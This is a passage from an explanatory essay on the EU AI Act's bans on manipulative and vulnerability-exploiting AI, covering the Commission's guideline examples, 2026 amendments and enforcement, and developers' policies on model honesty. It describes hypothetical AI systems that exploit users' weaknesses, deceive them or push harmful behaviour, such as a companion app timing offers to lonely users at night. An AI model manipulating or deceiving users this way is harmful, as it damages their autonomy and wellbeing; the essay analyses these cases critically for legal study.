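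### Consent, discomfort and foreseeable injury

Four other examples in the guidelines involve systems that are meant to help or entertain the user.

| System | What it does | Commission's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language course | Uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster | Not manipulative | It works openly and users freely consent |
| Stop-smoking chatbot | Uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking | Outside the ban | Its discomfort is temporary and its benefit lasting |
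| Wellbeing chatbot | Exploits individual vulnerabilities and gets some users to exercise without rest or water | Banned | A heart attack or similar harm is foreseeable, and the provider took too few precautions |
| Children's toy | Rewards increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects | Banned | It exploits children's curiosity and is likely to injure them |

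The language course is lawful because learners consent to its subliminal cues. They can't notice each cue, but they know the course uses them and can decline to take it.

The stop-smoking chatbot is harder to defend. The European Commission doesn't say that the chatbot's users know about the subliminal techniques or have agreed to them. Its argument is that the harm is small, the benefit is large and there is no hidden influence beyond promoting healthy habits. Many smokers would be glad of the result, but some might prefer to decide for themselves whether to quit and how. An opponent of paternalism would say that the chatbot wrongs those smokers even if their health improves. The ban doesn't address that complaint, because it requires significant harm as well as interference with someone's choice.

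The Commission sets a stricter condition for medical treatment. It says psychological treatment may use AI-enabled subliminal techniques if it follows applicable law and medical standards, including explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. A clinic using the spider program would have little need for this permission, because Ruth sees every spider and knows why it is there.

A company that sold the same program as a wellness game could avoid much of the law that applies to clinics. The European Commission's first yearly review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), discusses this problem for self-help therapy chatbots. A chatbot marketed for a specific mental health condition would probably count as a medical device and face strict controls. Most chatbots sold as wellbeing tools fall outside the AI Act's current list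 of high-risk uses, although the most harmful could fall under the bans. The Commission plans to monitor these chatbots and collect evidence before proposing changes.

The wellbeing chatbot in the table resembles Daniel's app. Its provider meant it to keep people healthy, and only certain users would follow the dangerous advice. The ban can still apply, because harm to one person is enough. If a chatbot encouraged 2% of its users to drink, the company couldn't defend it by pointing out that the other 98% got excellent advice. It could defend itself by showing that it had looked for such users and taken reasonable steps to protect them.

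The toy raises the level of challenge as the child progresses, much as X-Ray Tutor does for airport screeners. Screeners get better at their job by practicing on harder bags, but sending a child to a higher shelf mostly makes a fall more dangerous. The toy also uses the challenges to keep the child playing, so a child who lost interest and safely stopped would count as a failure.

### Loneliness, grief and other weak points outside the list

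The toy falls under point (b), which covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. As under point (a), the system must materially distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. But point (b) doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, and an authority doesn't have to show that the system weakened the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that the people point (b) protects already have less capacity to recognise or resist such practices.

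The vulnerability has to come from belonging to one of these groups. Children under 18 and older people qualify by age. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders someone's full participation in society. An economic situation can be lasting, such as extreme poverty, or temporary, such as unemployment or over-indebtedness. Nora, who is two months behind on rent, might qualify as over-indebted, but she probably wouldn't if she had missed only one payment.

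The Commission excludes grievances and loneliness because anyone can experience them. It doesn't mention grief, but the same reasoning would exclude it too. The list would also leave out most of the weak points that an adaptive system finds, such as Nora's habit of opening shared-document notices or a tendency to agree to things late at night.

Point (a) can still protect people with these weak points, as the Commission says about loneliness, but an authority has to prove more than under point (b). Suppose a companion app learns that a lonely user buys upgrades at two in the morning, and from then on makes truthful offers at that hour. Under point (a), the authority would have to show that the timing was a manipulative technique and that it appreciably weakened the user's ability to decide. The argument could succeed, because the Commission calls it manipulation when a system secretly reads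 consumers' emotions to offer more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. If the app exploited a user's intellectual disability in the same way, the authority could use point (b) without proving a manipulative technique or a weakened ability to decide. Under either point, it would also have to show significant harm, and a few upgrades might not be enough.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the list short, because everyone is sometimes tired, sad or in a hurry, and a ban on exploiting any weakness under the easier conditions of point (b) could cover much ordinary advertising. But the list works better against sellers that target groups than against systems that study individuals. Such a system can find a weakness that has no name, and the person may be no better able to resist than someone in a protected group.

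The system will sometimes target a protected group without being told to. The Commission says that choosing people by a proxy, such as a postcode that closely tracks poverty, can count as exploiting their economic situation. Broad details, such as someone's phone model, usually don't. A record of clicks on wage offers could well be a proxy for debt. The Commission doesn't automatically treat accidental bias as exploitation, but it does if an operator knows that the bias is unlawfully discriminatory and likely to cause significant harm, and fails to correct it. An employer that noticed its system sending most of its wage offers to the lowest-paid staff would therefore be in a weaker position than one that had never checked. To avoid giving employers a reason not to check, authorities would have to consider what an employer could have foreseen as well as what it knew.

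### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the wording of points (a) and (b) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans took effect on December 2. The European Commission had concluded that the existing bans didn't cover these systems, because the systems harm the people depicted without manipulating them into doing anything.

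In the same review, the Commission looked at 547 responses to a public consultation and 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Slightly more than 10% of respondents wanted further prohibitions. Several raised addictive design and manipulative interfaces, and companion and therapy chatbots came up repeatedly. The Commission judged that points (a) and (b) already covered the worst cases and marked the rest for monitoring. The incident reports don't show whether it was right, because they come mostly from news coverage and people whom a chatbot has subtly manipulated are unlikely to tell a journalist.

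About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Forum says the bans became enforceable on August 2, 2025, whereas the Commission says the rules on enforcement applied only from August 2, 2026. The dates probably differ because the Act's provisions on fines applied a year earlier than those on supervision. In May 2026, member states were still choosing their authorities.

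The July amendments gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, detailed powers over the systems it supervises directly. The Office can order a company to explain its AI system and give access to it, and it can inspect the company's premises and impose fines. A company that refuses to cooperate may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Access could matter a great deal in a case about targeting, because standard tests missed the targeting in Williams and colleagues' models.

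Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. Nora can do this because she will learn about her wage offer as soon as the teaching page opens. But the user of the companion app sees only a series of honest offers and may never suspect a violation.

### Other EU law on tests, emotions and staff records

The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A clinic can use a skin sensor to detect a patient's fear, but a school in the EU couldn't use the same sensor to check whether a maths test was making a pupil anxious, even to give the pupil easier questions. An emergency call centre that measured trainees' stress from their voices would have to argue that it did so for safety. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally lawful, but the European Commission notes that it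 counts as high-risk and that operators have to tell people about it.

Many adaptive tests will face the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules cover AI that decides who gets into a school or university, evaluates what students have learned, or monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Providers will have to manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. The European Union has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

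Whether a phishing system is high-risk may depend on how the employer uses a click. If the click goes into Nora's performance review, the system helps to evaluate her as a worker. The employer has a better argument that the system is a teaching aid if only a trainer sees the click and uses it to choose her next lesson. The Commission's review found that personalised learning software doesn't usually pose a comparable risk for people who study independently, but an employee who has to take a course isn't doing that. The review had found no incidents involving such software and little evidence of harm, which fits the mild effects of adaptive testing in the experiments.

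The weakness record is personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to it whether or not AI is involved. An employer needs a legal basis for keeping the record, must tell staff what it collects and may hold no more than it needs. Nora can also ask for a copy of her record. Consent is a poor legal basis because it must be freely given, and European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually do that, since refusing their employer may have consequences. An employer would more plausibly rely on its legitimate interest in security, which it has to balance against the interests of its staff. It would struggle to show that it needs years of individual results while the benefit of personalised lessons remains unproven.

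Consumer law covers less serious harm than the AI Act does. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices bans misleading and aggressive treatment of consumers, and the European Commission points out that the harm doesn't have to be significant. If Daniel's app manipulated him into a subscription he didn't want, he might have a case even if he lost only a small sum. The directive doesn't help Nora, because she isn't her employer's customer. The AI Act does protect her, but only against significant harm. If a cruel exercise did her modest damage, she would have to rely on data protection law, national employment law or her union.

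### What developers tell their own models

AI developers' policies can apply to manipulation that is too minor for the EU's ban. Suppose Daniel is trying to drink less and wants to know whether he could turn down a drink he wasn't expecting to be offered. He asks his coaching app to send him a fake message from a friend sometime in the next month, inviting him to a bar. The app would be deceiving him, but in EU law his request would count in the company's favour because he knows the method and chose it freely. However, if he accepted the invitation, he would end up alone in a bar, and the company could have foreseen that.

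The OpenAI *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and its stated goals include meeting the needs of users and developers without causing serious harm. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, which includes the Model Spec and the instructions of developers and users. OpenAI doesn't want them to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. By default, the 2025 version barred models from lying to users. Users could lift that rule, to play a bluffing game, for example, but companies building on the model could not. Daniel could therefore ask for the fake invitation, but the company behind his app couldn't decide to send one for his own good.

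In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are usually the clearest sign of what a person wants. On a natural reading, the coach could still do as Daniel asked, but it would have to consider whether a trip to a bar served his wish to drink less. It might instead suggest a fake offer he could answer only by text. If he had only said "do whatever it takes to keep me sober", his words would be much weaker evidence that he wanted the app to lie to him.

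Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about lying. It says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, even with white lies. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. According to the constitution, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about.

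These rules apply to sincere statements, so Claude can play a part in a role-play that the user has set up. If Daniel asked Claude to play a pushy friend so that he could practise refusing, nobody would be meaningfully deceived. The surprise invitation is harder to classify because, although Daniel set it up, he is meant to mistake it for a real message three weeks later. Claude could comfortably tell him about the arrangement, since he proposed it, which suggests that the constitution might allow the exercise. However, the constitution's emphasis on users' wellbeing would count against sending the message in a week when Daniel was struggling.

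Google DeepMind treats manipulation mainly as a dangerous capability. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out when a model has become capable enough to need extra safeguards. The addition concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company's experiment with 10,101 people shows how one might measure such influence. But a threshold for harm on that scale hardly covers one coach and one fake invitation, so a model could mislead Daniel every Friday and still stay well below it.

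These honesty rules give Nora little protection. When her employer's security team asks a model to write a false wage offer, the team is the user, and the model isn't lying to it. Whether the model should help then depends on its rules about harm to other people. Security training is a legitimate reason to write a fake email, but a thief can give the same reason, and the model usually can't check who is asking. A developer could have its models offer a dull notice about file storage whenever someone asks for a lure about wages, bonuses or leave. This would still let trainers run a hard test, but it would deny thieves the kind of lure that works best on people who need money.
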